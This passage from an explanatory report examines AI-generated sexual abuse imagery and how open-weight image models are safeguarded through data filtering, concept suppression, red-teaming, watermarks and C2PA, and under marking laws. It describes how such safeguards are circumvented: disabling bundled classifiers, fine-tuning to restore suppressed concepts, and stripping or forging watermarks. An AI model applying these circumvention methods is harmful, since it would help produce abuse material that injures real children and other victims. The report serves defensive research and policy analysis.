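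Offenders also use fake images for blackmail. Among reports of financial sexual extortion in which researchers could identify the method, 11 per cent involved threats that used fabricated sexual images of the child. Telling children never to send nude pictures can't protect them from this. Offenders also use such threats to make children produce real images.

Modified models also harm survivors of earlier abuse. Offenders have fine-tuned models on old abuse images to produce new ones of the same child, sometimes more violent than the originals. Hash matching, which checks files against lists of known images, doesn't detect the new ones, so it protects survivors less than it used to.

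Little research so far has directly studied the victims of generated images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the images cause a distinct pattern of trauma. They expect the known effects of circulating real abuse images, including post-traumatic stress, shame and self-blame, to persist when offenders alter and multiply those images. That seems a safe inference for survivors. For a child whose school photo someone has altered, the evidence comes more from victims' accounts and from surveys in which young people say such images do harm.

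Some philosophers have argued that sexual material showing no real child might be harmless, or might even prevent abuse by giving people another outlet. A few population studies found lower rates of sexual offences where pornography became easier to get, but these were natural experiments, and their results have many possible explanations. On the other side, Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey of people who used CSAM, in which heavier use was associated with more attempts to contact children. This is also a correlation, and people already inclined to seek contact may use more CSAM.

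The evidence doesn't settle whether generated material replaces abuse or encourages it. A more immediate problem with the argument for harmlessness is that it covers only images with no connection to a real child, and much of the material described here does have one. Even a wholly invented image can do damage if it is realistic enough, because investigators may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist while a real child waits for help.

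## Safeguards built into the weights

Everyone in this trade, from hobbyists with adapters to the operators of nudifiers, starts from model weights that a developer chose to publish. The developer can't patch or recall copies after publication. To make its model less useful for NCII and CSAM on other people's computers, the developer has to act before release, in a way users can't easily undo.

### Why a bundled filter is optional

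A safety classifier that a developer publishes with the weights is easy to leave out. Kamachee and colleagues point out that one small change to the code that runs Stable Diffusion switches off its classifier.

According to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open-weight models, and the licences for the most capable models require people to use the filters. A business with a reputation to protect will probably comply, but somebody at home can ignore the licence without anyone finding out. The 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] models don't have this condition, because they come under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model card for one of them, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, adds that nothing in the card restricts that licence.

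Some newer safeguards act inside the generator as it produces an image, but they are still software around the weights. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, estimate the finished picture at each step, score how safe the estimate is, and adjust the encoded prompt to raise the score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, weaken the influence of risky words as the model runs. On prompts that always produced sexual content in an unprotected FLUX model, this cut the rate to 45.9 per cent, and on Qwen-Image the rate fell to 38.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user can't change the model or tamper with the defence. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but users who download the model can do both.

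Training-data filtering and concept suppression both change the model's weights. Filtering keeps a kind of image out of the training set so that the model never learns to draw it, and suppression trains a finished model to stop drawing it.

### Deciding what to remove

Removing known abuse images from the training data is not enough to prevent a model from generating CSAM, because generators can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on some images of children and others of adult nudity may be able to do this, so the developer also has to remove at least one of those two categories from the training data.

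Child-safety groups, including Thorn, recommend removing children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. Black Forest Labs filters out nudity and pornography instead, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation to find known child sexual abuse material.

Removing every picture of a person from the training data would be more thorough, but few customers would want the resulting model. Researchers who trained a model this way couldn't get it to draw people at all, even in harmless images.

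### How many attempts a filter costs

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's security through a game, a method borrowed from cryptography. If the weights are available, an adversary may first alter the model. The adversary then picks a prompt and starting noise, generates a picture, and wins if the picture is of the forbidden kind.

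Let r be the chance of winning with one picture. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one win in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The number of attempts needed to succeed with probability a is therefore the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ a

Suppose an adversary wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (a = 0.95). If each attempt succeeds with probability r = 0.2, the adversary needs 14 attempts, because the chance that 13 all fail is 0.8^13, or 5.5 per cent. If r is 0.01, the adversary needs 299. For small r the number is close to 3/r, so a safeguard that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed increases the number of attempts needed about tenfold.

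Whether 299 attempts are a serious obstacle depends on where the model runs. The operator of a hosted service could notice them in an account's history. A user running the model on a private machine could make them in about 50 minutes, at ten seconds per picture.

Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer set a target for the total time, such as 20 years, and count both parts of the work:

time to alter the model + n × time per picture

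If each picture took ten seconds and nobody could alter the model, it would meet the 20-year target only if fewer than about one attempt in 21 million succeeded. For open weights, the time needed to alter the model matters more. Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence should make successfully altering a model about as much work as training one from scratch.

### What filtered models could still draw

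Creţu and colleagues couldn't legally or ethically test the generation of child sexual abuse material, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. The child represents the concept that the developer removes from the training data, and the glasses represent the concept that remains.

To find the pictures of children they wanted to remove, the researchers tested more than 20 automatic methods on pictures that people had labelled by hand. The best method combined a model that answers questions about images with a long list of words for children. It caught 93.9 per cent of the pictures of children, but it also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures that showed only adults. When the researchers ran it on CC3M, a public dataset of 2.3 million captioned pictures, it removed 27.2 per cent of them. Only about 7 per cent of the dataset showed a child, so roughly three quarters of the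 removed pictures had no child in them.

They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of CC3M and of LAION-Face, a larger collection of pictures with faces. The two models in each pair had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order. Human raters judged the results.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
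| Child images caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images left in | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Attempts needed for 95% success after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| The same, with automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Extra attempts compared with the unfiltered model, after fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |

Filtering made the forbidden picture harder to get, and the raters were clearly less confident that the filtered models had produced one. But twelve attempts is very few, and by the formula it means that between 22 and 24 per cent of attempts succeeded.

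The model trained on the larger dataset was easier to misuse, and Creţu and colleagues expect this trend to continue, because the same filter misses more pictures in a larger dataset. In a dataset of 2 billion pictures with the same share of pictures of children, a detector that catches 93.9 per cent of those showing children would miss more than 8 million.

The figure of twelve attempts seems to understate how well the filter worked against pictures of young children. An attempt counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child with glasses. With the filter, raters put the average age of these children at about 15, compared with between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models.

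Fine-tuning removed most of the limited protection that filtering provided. After minutes of fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, though the children in their pictures still looked about three years older. Creţu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on particular individuals and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered versions. They made only ten pictures per person with each model, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

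To test whether a better detector would have made the filter work, the researchers needed something that was certainly absent from a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. Because the name might have helped ("gatito" is Spanish for "kitten"), they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85.

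The test concepts, a cartoon cat and a child in glasses, are very different from CSAM. The stand-in involves faces and clothed people, while a real offender would care about other things, and it is hard to say whether this makes the filter seem more or less effective than it is. The datasets were also small, and the architecture dates from 2022. Still, the conclusion about fine-tuning doesn't rest on these experiments alone. Hobbyists have been teaching open models new faces, characters and poses for years, and for fine-tuning, a filtered concept is just another new subject.

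Filtering also made some harmless pictures worse. Overall quality scores hardly changed, but one filtered model had more trouble drawing a playground, presumably because most playground photos included children. Women generated for the prompt "mother" looked older. A detector that flagged images less readily fixed some of these problems but created others.

### What most people did with a filtered model

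Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers no protection for open-weight models. The history of Stable Diffusion seems to point the other way.

Stability AI trained the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion on largely uncurated web data, including pornography. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training data. SDXL followed in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivative models on Civitai that carried a sexual tag and reported their ratio to the other derivatives. The last column here is the count divided by that ratio.

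| Base model | Sexual derivatives | Ratio to other derivatives | Other derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 | about 900 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

Sexual pictures followed the same pattern. Three search terms returned 128 results for 2.x, at least 179,000 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

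The filter explains at most part of the roughly 200-fold drop from 37,075 to 186, because derivatives unrelated to sex also fell, by a factor of about 80 (last column). People disliked version 2.x in general. It was worse at celebrities and artists' styles, it used a different text encoder, and it came out only three months after 1.x, when hobbyists had already built tools and adapters for the older model. The ratio of sexual to other derivatives was about 2.5 times lower for 2.x than for 1.x, and about 3.5 times lower than for SDXL.

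These smaller factors may be too low because the filter itself helped make 2.0 unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't produce sexual content. If many hobbyists left for that reason and took their harmless projects with them, dividing by general popularity removes part of the filter's effect. The filter's true effect on the number of sexual derivatives is probably somewhere between 2.5-fold and 200-fold, and these data can't narrow that range much.

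Stability AI's report on SDXL also doesn't give details of sexual content in the model's training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the results that the company started including such content again. That is plausible, but because the inference relies on the results, the third row can't serve as independent proof.

Both findings can be true. Creţu and colleagues found that a determined person can do nearly everything with a filtered model, while Kamachee and colleagues found that most people in practice chose a model that already worked. People could fine-tune a new ability into 2.x, but they had little reason to when they could download 1.x instead.

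This explanation also limits how far the Stable Diffusion result generalizes. The filtered model was unattractive because people had an easy alternative. If every developer had filtered, somebody would have had a much stronger reason to restore the missing ability, and once that person shared the restored model on a hub, people unwilling to do the work themselves could have downloaded it.

Older unfiltered models will remain available, and Stable Diffusion and its descendants still underlie most of the sexual models on the hubs. A developer that filters its new model can, however, avoid giving users of those models a better one. The benefit depends on how much better the new model is and how long it takes someone to fine-tune around the filter.

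Filtering also works only if the developer does it seriously, and a claim to have filtered the training data can describe anything from a strict removal of nudity to the deletion of a few extreme cases. Alibaba reported in one sentence, without details, that it scored and filtered inappropriate content in all the training data for its open video model Wan. Wan nevertheless made up 62 per cent of the sexual results when Kamachee and colleagues searched for video models on Civitai and an archive of it, compared with 41 per cent of the other results.

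### How concept suppression works

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers try to modify one that is already trained. The usual approach uses what the model has learned about a concept to steer it away from generating that concept.

The older Stable Diffusion models on which most of this work relies predict the noise in a picture. Let P(x, c) be the original model's prediction for a noisy picture x and a description c. The developer runs the original model twice on the same noisy picture, once with the unwanted concept as the description and once with a blank. The difference between the two predictions is the push that the word gives to the picture. The developer then sets a target that pushes the other way:

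target = P(x, blank) − λ·[P(x, concept) − P(x, blank)]

Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the new model's prediction for the concept and this target. λ sets the strength. Suppose the original model predicts 0.5 for one value in the grid with a blank description and 0.8 with the word "gun". With λ = 1, the target is 0.2. After enough training, the word "gun" steers the picture away from guns.

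This slightly simplifies the version in *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). Other methods use a formula to edit the relevant tables of weights directly, or weaken the connections through which a word affects the picture. Na and colleagues note that training-based methods often need curated examples and a lot of computing, and can make the model worse at everything else.

The recipe changes how the model responds to a word, but may leave it able to draw what the word names. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) concludes that current methods mainly disrupt the link between text and image and don't fully remove the concept. *VisualErase* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from attacks that recover a concept without using text, and argues that a robust method has to remove the visual route to the concept as well as the verbal one.

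### A dog can bring back the guns

Li and colleagues tested whether suppression survives ordinary fine-tuning. They suppressed guns in Stable Diffusion with seven methods, including their own, SHACE. Then they fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog, as a pet owner might, using three common techniques.

The table gives the success rate of one automated attack, which searches for prompts that still produce the suppressed object.

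| Suppression method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 51% | 60% | 46% |
| UCE | 36% | 48% | 42% | 56% |
| FMN | 64% | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| SPM | 60% | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 48% | 40% | 38% |
| ResAlign | 36% | 56% | 36% | 34% |
| SHACE | 10% | 16% | 18% | 22% |

Apart from SHACE, the methods that looked best at first lost the most effectiveness. Co-Erasing went from 10 per cent to between 38 and 48 per cent. FMN and SPM changed little, but they had hardly suppressed anything to begin with. A developer that tested its model only on release day could easily have picked Co-Erasing over ResAlign and ended up with no better protection.

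A different attack became less successful against some of the models after fine-tuning, so retraining doesn't always restore a concept. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of two, which would fit about 50 prompts per test. If so, a change of a few points reflects only a couple of images.

SHACE freezes 30 of a generator's many "attention heads", small components that determine which words and which parts of the picture influence each other, and stores the suppression elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that these heads behave much the same through many kinds of fine-tuning. They argue that later fine-tuning tends to pull the heads back towards their original behaviour, so any suppression stored there gets lost.

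Freezing clearly helps. After fine-tuning on the dog pictures, the attack's success rate rose by only 6 points with the selected heads frozen, compared with 40 points (from 4 to 44 per cent) without freezing. But the rise was also only 8 points when the researchers froze 30 heads at random, and 10 when they froze the 30 least stable heads. In tests this small, those three results are practically the same. Careful selection did give much better initial suppression, but most of the resistance to fine-tuning seems to come from freezing some heads, and which ones may not matter very much.

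Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against someone fine-tuning the model on the suppressed concept.

### The claim of 2,500 steps

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that, according to Kamachee and colleagues, made models resist up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

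Ordinary suppression makes the model's output wrong, but the internal layers may still hold a good representation of the concept, which fine-tuning can quickly reconnect to the output. Abdalla and colleagues draw on a result from information theory that the output can't contain more information about the input than the layers before it do. Erasing the concept from the internal layers therefore removes it from the output too.

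GIFT therefore alternates between two kinds of training. On harmless pictures it uses the normal objective, to keep the model useful. On harmful ones it minimises

−(prediction error) + β·(distance between the internal layers' activity and random noise)

The term with the minus sign makes the model worse at generating harmful images, the other term scrambles the layers' representations of those images, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

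In a test on Van Gogh's style, a model with ordinary suppression (ESD) relearned the style within 100 training steps. GIFT blocked relearning completely for about 600 steps. After that, the GIFT model began to produce pictures similar to its training examples, but they didn't follow the prompt, so a request for a cat in Van Gogh's style didn't produce a cat. An earlier method, IMMA, prevented relearning by making the model produce pure noise, which also spoiled the model for everyone else.

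The evidence on sexual content is thin. It includes only sample pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The researchers protected against one concept at a time, and their simulated attacker had only part of a set of 40 images. The test stopped at 2,500 steps, so it doesn't show whether the method would have held beyond that.

In any case, 2,500 steps isn't long. Creţu and colleagues ran their fine-tune for 5,000, which took minutes. (Abdalla and a colleague from *GIFT* are also among Creţu's co-authors, so the people working on this defence know the problem well.) The result is encouraging because it shows that resistance is possible, but the defence is untested against someone willing to run fine-tuning for a whole weekend.

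Nearly all of this research may also be hard to apply to newer models. Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x handle text and image in fairly separate parts, and most suppression methods exploit that separation. FLUX and Qwen-Image process both together. Zhang and colleagues argue that many of the older methods don't transfer effectively to these newer designs, and that the one early attempt at a method for them suppresses concepts poorly and takes too long to train. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 therefore can't simply choose the best-performing method in Li's table.

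### What Black Forest Labs tested

Black Forest Labs' February 2026 account of its safeguards for FLUX.2 is the most detailed that any developer of open-weight image models has made public. The company filtered its training data, then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress NCII and CSAM, both in images generated from written prompts and in edits of uploaded photos.

The developer hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the models before each of five releases. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some of which asked for forbidden pictures directly, while others disguised the request or tried to assemble such a picture from innocent parts. Human labellers judged the results. For potential non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they considered, among other things, whether the person was undressed and still identifiable.

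The FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 did worst. Suppression cut failures in the FLUX.2 models by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The small [klein] models, which their developer expects people to run at home most often, failed least often.

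The second result is more informative because it compares earlier and finished versions of the same models. The earlier versions had presumably learned from the same filtered data, yet they failed about 4 to 50 times as often as the finished models. So on these prompts, suppression prevented most of the failures that remained after filtering.

The comparison with rivals needs more caution. Black Forest Labs paid for the evaluation and had Cinder test its models at early, intermediate and final stages, so its engineers could fix what Cinder found, an opportunity the rivals did not have. A model that has been through several rounds of testing with one firm will probably do better on that firm's prompts than on another's. The company also reports failure rates only relative to HunyuanImage 3.0, so a tenfold advantage could mean 5 per cent against 50, or 0.5 against 5.

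Even so, practice is unlikely to explain the whole tenfold gap. Someone who downloads FLUX.2 and simply types in a request probably gets an abusive picture much less often than with the other models in the comparison, and many people never try anything more.

Cinder's evaluation did not measure what happens after fine-tuning or with a LoRA adapter, as Black Forest Labs says. The trade in modified models depends on this kind of alteration. The company expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing that an abuser needs. It may be right, but it offers no measurement, and the dog pictures are a reason to want one.

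### What other developers report, and the missing test

No equivalent evaluation seems to exist for FLUX 3 Image Klein, the successor released in October 2026. Black Forest Labs says the base version is built for fine-tuning, and tools for training LoRA adapters supported it from the first day. Most customers want this from an open model, but it also makes what the FLUX.2 evaluation did not test more important for the new model.

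Alibaba and Tencent don't appear to have published anything comparable for their image models. The best evidence of their practices comes from video models. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video model families. The report on Alibaba's Wan had one sentence on filtering. The report on Tencent's HunyuanVideo contained nothing on filtering or suppression, though the model's licence prohibits NCII. NVIDIA, an American company, did describe testing its Cosmos models for sexual content and CSAM.

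The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had filtered the data and tested for sexual content but didn't explain how. The search covered only reports in English, so the Chinese companies may have published more in Chinese. Developers may also have taken precautions that they left out of their technical reports, but outsiders have no way to check.

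None of the ten reported testing a model under fine-tuning. OpenAI did this in 2025 for its open-weight language models, training them for harmful tasks before release to see how dangerous a hostile user could make them. An image developer could use the measure that Creţu and colleagues propose to publish, for each model, how long it takes to restore a suppressed ability and how many attempts a user then needs. It could run the test directly for guns or a dead painter's style, but for CSAM it would have to use a lawful stand-in, which would make the results less certain.

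## Marking images as AI-made

Developers build safeguards into the weights to stop a model from making harmful pictures. Provenance metadata attached to the file and watermarks hidden in the pixels instead let people who later see a picture find out that a model made it. With open weights, it matters a lot when the mark is added, because a user can skip any step that happens outside the model.

### Four ways to mark a picture

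The leading standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. When a service generates an image, its software writes a short record with details such as which company's model made the image and when. It then computes a fingerprint of the image and uses a private key, a secret number only the company holds, to sign the record and fingerprint together. Anyone can check the signature with free software, and the check fails if someone has altered a pixel or a word of the record.

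Nobody can forge the signature on a C2PA record without the key, but removing the record takes no skill. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and many apps drop metadata when they shrink or re-save a photo. Some cameras also sign their photos, so C2PA can support a claim that a picture is real, but somebody could get a genuine camera signature by photographing an AI image on a good screen.

Google DeepMind's SynthID adds a watermark to an image after generation. One neural network changes the pixels very slightly, and a second network, trained together with the first, detects the change. The method works with any generator because it needs only the finished picture. Google keeps the detector on its own servers, so people have to check a picture through a service such as the Gemini app. The watermark is much harder to lose than metadata because it survives screenshots, but heavy editing or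 having another model redraw the picture can destroy it.

Stable Signature, which researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published in 2023, puts the watermark into the generator's decoder, which produces the final pixels. The researchers first trained a network to read a 48-bit message, a string of 48 ones and zeros, from a picture. They then fine-tuned the decoder to minimise

(errors in the message) + λ·(visible difference from the original decoder's picture)

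The message term trains the decoder to embed the same 48 bits in every image it generates. The other term keeps the mark invisible, and λ sets the balance between the two. Because the decoder adds the mark as it generates the image, there is no separate marking step to skip, and anyone who has the reading network can check for the message. In the researchers' tests, detection still worked for more than 90 per cent of images after cropping removed nine tenths of the content. Distorting the pixels enough can still corrupt the message.

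Tree-Ring, also from 2023, marks the random noise that generation starts from. The software hides a pattern of concentric rings in the frequencies of that noise, meaning its mixture of coarse and fine ripples. The pattern influences the layout of the whole picture, but in a way viewers wouldn't notice. To find it, a checker runs the generator backwards, from the finished picture to the starting noise, and compares the result with the rings. This requires the secret pattern and either the original generator or a similar one. The reconstructed noise is approximate, and editing the picture makes it less accurate, so a heavily altered picture may no longer show the pattern.

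A 2024 successor, Gaussian Shading, stores a message instead of a fixed pattern. The message and a secret key together determine whether each number in the starting noise is positive or negative. The signs look random to anyone without the key.

Autoregressive generators draw a picture token by token, so they have no starting noise to mark. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute, which comes from language models. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" sets, and the software makes the green ones slightly more likely. A checker with the key turns the picture back into tokens and counts the green ones. If half of all tokens are green, an unmarked picture of 256 tokens should have about 128 green ones, and the chance of it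 having 168 or more is less than one in a million.

### How sure a detector can be

The same reasoning works for a message of k bits. An unmarked picture contains no message, so each bit that the detector reads from it is, in effect, a coin toss. Suppose the detector reports a mark when at least t of the bits match. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a random string matches that well:

[C(k, t) + C(k, t + 1) + … + C(k, k)] ÷ 2^k

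Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k bits match. For k = 48 and t = 41, the sum in the brackets is 87,825,941 and 2^48 is about 281 trillion. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 3.1 in 10 million.

The main advantage of a watermark is its low false-alarm rate. A social network that checked a billion unmarked photographs at this rate would wrongly flag about 310 of them. It would wrongly flag 8 million at the 0.8 per cent error rate of the Canadian election study's detector, which didn't rely on marks.

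A stricter threshold would reduce the 310 further, but the detector would also miss more marked pictures. The last column gives the share of marked pictures that the detector would still recognise if an edit, such as strong compression, flipped each of their bits with a probability of 10 per cent.

| Matching bits required, out of 48 | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures | Marked pictures recognised after the edit |
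|---|---|---|
| 38 | about 31,000 | 99% |
| 41 | about 310 | 90% |
| 44 | about 1 | 47% |

Three extra bits nearly eliminate the false alarms but make the detector miss more than half of the edited pictures. A longer message would ease this trade-off but is harder to hide without harming the picture.

The calculation also assumes that the detector compares each picture with a single message. A company could instead give every customer a different message, to trace a picture to the person who made it. With a million customers and the same 41-bit threshold, an unmarked photograph would match at least one customer's message about 27 per cent of the time. Tracing a picture to a particular customer therefore requires a far longer message or a far stricter threshold than only recognising the company's own pictures.

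The bits read from real photographs may also not behave like coin tosses, because a reading network can favour certain bits on, say, pictures of blue sky. The formula gives the rate under ideal conditions, so a developer still has to measure it on real images, and measuring a rate of 3 in 10 million directly takes a lot of photographs.

Researchers often report results at a false-alarm rate much higher than a large platform could use. Müller and colleagues give the share of marked pictures detected at a rate of 1 per cent, which would mean 10 million false alarms per billion photographs. A watermark that fails at that rate would do even worse at a lower one.

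### Removing marks and faking them

Ordinary editing is the simplest test of a watermark. Müller and colleagues examined three watermarks for token-based generators and found that compression, added noise, colour changes and geometric changes could disturb detection of all three. Such edits can happen without any intent to remove the watermark. Messaging apps, for example, routinely compress photos.

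Deliberate removal worked even better. In most cases, the researchers could remove the three token-based marks with little damage to the picture and without access to the generator or the secret settings. An earlier attack, *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025), also needed no access to the detector. It reduced the best detection rate to 43 per cent even for watermarks that change a picture's overall structure, which are usually the hardest to remove.

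Someone can also forge a mark by adding it to a picture that shouldn't have one. In 2025, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues showed in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* that an attacker could forge Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading marks with one marked picture and an unrelated model. The token-based marks in the 2026 study resisted forgery better, because an attacker needed the exact network that the checker uses to turn pictures back into tokens.

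The fourth watermark in the 2026 study, BitMark, withstood removal, but the researchers could forge it. They added its trace to a real photograph of a frog, with little visible change. Before the forgery, an unmarked picture had a 2 per cent chance of matching the watermark as well as this photograph did, which isn't suspicious. Afterwards the chance was 1 in 10^19, so the detector treated the photograph as certainly AI-made. The researchers had to query the detector while developing the forgery, but could then use the same settings on any number of photographs.

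BitMark's designers wanted the mark to survive when somebody trains a new model on marked pictures, so that companies could recognise AI images and keep them out of training data. Müller and colleagues found that a detector couldn't both accept these inherited marks and reject forged ones. They point out that photographers might welcome forgery, since a false AI mark could keep their work out of training data. A politician could also put a false mark on an embarrassing genuine photo to pass it off as AI-made.

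These experiments used research models and tested three of the four watermarks on images no larger than 512 pixels on a side. They provide little evidence about SynthID, which works differently and has had far more engineering. But resisting removal and resisting forgery make competing demands on a watermark's design, and the 2026 results suggest that a watermark that resists one well may not resist the other.

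Using both kinds of mark helps because their weaknesses differ. A C2PA signature is very hard to forge but very easy to remove, while a watermark is harder to remove but may be forgeable. An intact signature and a matching watermark together are strong evidence of a picture's origin. If a picture has only a watermark, a checker should ask who could have produced the watermark.

### Who controls the mark

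When one company's assistant calls another company's image service, the service can mark the picture before returning it. OpenAI applies the SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API, which other companies use to access its models. Pictures sent to an assistant built on the API are therefore already watermarked. The company running the assistant could still strip the metadata, by accident or on purpose, so both companies have to take care to preserve it.

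A company that hosts a model with public weights can also mark every image it delivers. Black Forest Labs attaches provenance metadata to images made on its hosted services, and its repositories link to C2PA so that developers who download its FLUX models can add the metadata themselves. Two identical FLUX images may therefore be marked differently, depending on who ran the model.

Someone who runs an image generator on their own machine controls nearly every marking step. Code that runs after the generator adds the metadata and a SynthID-style watermark, and the user can skip that code. In the original release of Stable Diffusion, a user could turn off the watermark by disabling one line. A Tree-Ring pattern is added to the starting noise before the generator runs, but the user can start from ordinary random noise instead and get an equally good picture.

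Signed metadata is also hard to trust when the generator runs on a user's own machine. If the developer includes its private key in the download, any user could extract it and sign anything in the developer's name, including a real photograph. If each user signs with their own key instead, the signature shows that somebody made the record but gives a stranger little reason to trust it.

Only a watermark built into the weights, such as Stable Signature, stays with the model by default. It should survive much of what hobbyists do, because LoRA adapters usually modify the main image network and not the decoder, which holds the watermark. But a determined user can replace the decoder or train it further. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) found that fine-tuning the decoder could remove the watermark while preserving image quality. Models such as HiDream-O1 have no separate decoder, so the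 watermark would have to go into the same network that people fine-tune.

Marking images by default can still matter even if users can turn it off. Most people who share harmless pictures have no reason to remove an invisible mark. If developers built watermarks into the decoders of the main open models, and popular programs such as ComfyUI left them in place, many more pictures made on private machines would be recognisable as AI-made. The people who removed the marks would mostly be those with something to hide, whom fact-checkers most want to find.

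### What the assistants attach and viewers see

ChatGPT's pictures carry both C2PA metadata and SynthID. Google's Gemini also uses SynthID, and in November 2025 Google began adding C2PA metadata to pictures from its newer image model. It is less clear which marks Grok and Qwen Chat attach. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission's (2026) list of companies that had signed the European Union's voluntary code on marking included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, but not xAI or Alibaba. Companies that have not signed may still mark their pictures, and the underlying law also applies to them in Europe.

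Viewers also have to see the mark. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with its C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description, where many people would not look. This was a single video, and platforms may have improved since, but it shows that a company can mark its output properly without most viewers learning that it is AI-made.

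Each watermark needs its own detector, so somebody who finds a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' tools. A negative result from Google's detector doesn't rule out another company's watermark. Companies that signed the European code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by adding a public signal that shows which detector to use.

### What a mark can prove

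An intact C2PA signature shows that a particular company's system processed the file. A watermark is weaker evidence of this, because watermarks have been forged. Neither shows that the scene is false. If someone uses an assistant to brighten a genuine photograph of a flood, the result may carry the same mark as an image of an invented flood. Metadata can record what the tool changed, which a bare watermark usually can't do.

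A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real, because the mark may have been lost or the generator may never have added one. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed are fake, half of the fakes come from services that mark them, and 80 per cent of those marks survive. A checker that detected every surviving mark would find 40 fakes and leave 60 among the 960 unmarked pictures. An unmarked picture would then have about a 6 per cent chance of being fake, down from 10 per cent before the check. Even that small reduction may not apply to pictures made to deceive, because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output.

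Marks also do little for a person whose fake nude image is circulating. People on X could tell the undressed pictures were AI-made because Grok had posted them, but the images were humiliating anyway. A mark can help afterwards, since a company name and a time in the metadata give the victim or the police a lead. It might also save investigators from looking for a child who doesn't exist, but they would have to be careful if the mark can be forged, because an offender could add one to a photograph of real abuse.

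### Marking laws in December 2026

The European Union, California and China all require some companies to mark AI-made images.

| Jurisdiction | Marking duty applies from | Who must mark | Models for download |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | companies that put an image-generating system on the EU market | model developers encouraged to build in marks |
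| California | 2 August 2026 | producers of systems with more than 1 million monthly users | duty on download sites from 1 January 2027 |
| China | 1 September 2025 | online services for the public in China | no separate rule |

In Europe, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that put systems on the market, to mark output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. New systems have had to comply since 2 August and existing ones since 2 December, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave existing systems four extra months. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, confirms both dates. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission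 Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

Article 50(4) separately requires people who use a system professionally to disclose deepfakes. The Act calls these users "deployers", using the word more narrowly than others in this field do, and excludes anyone acting in a purely personal capacity.

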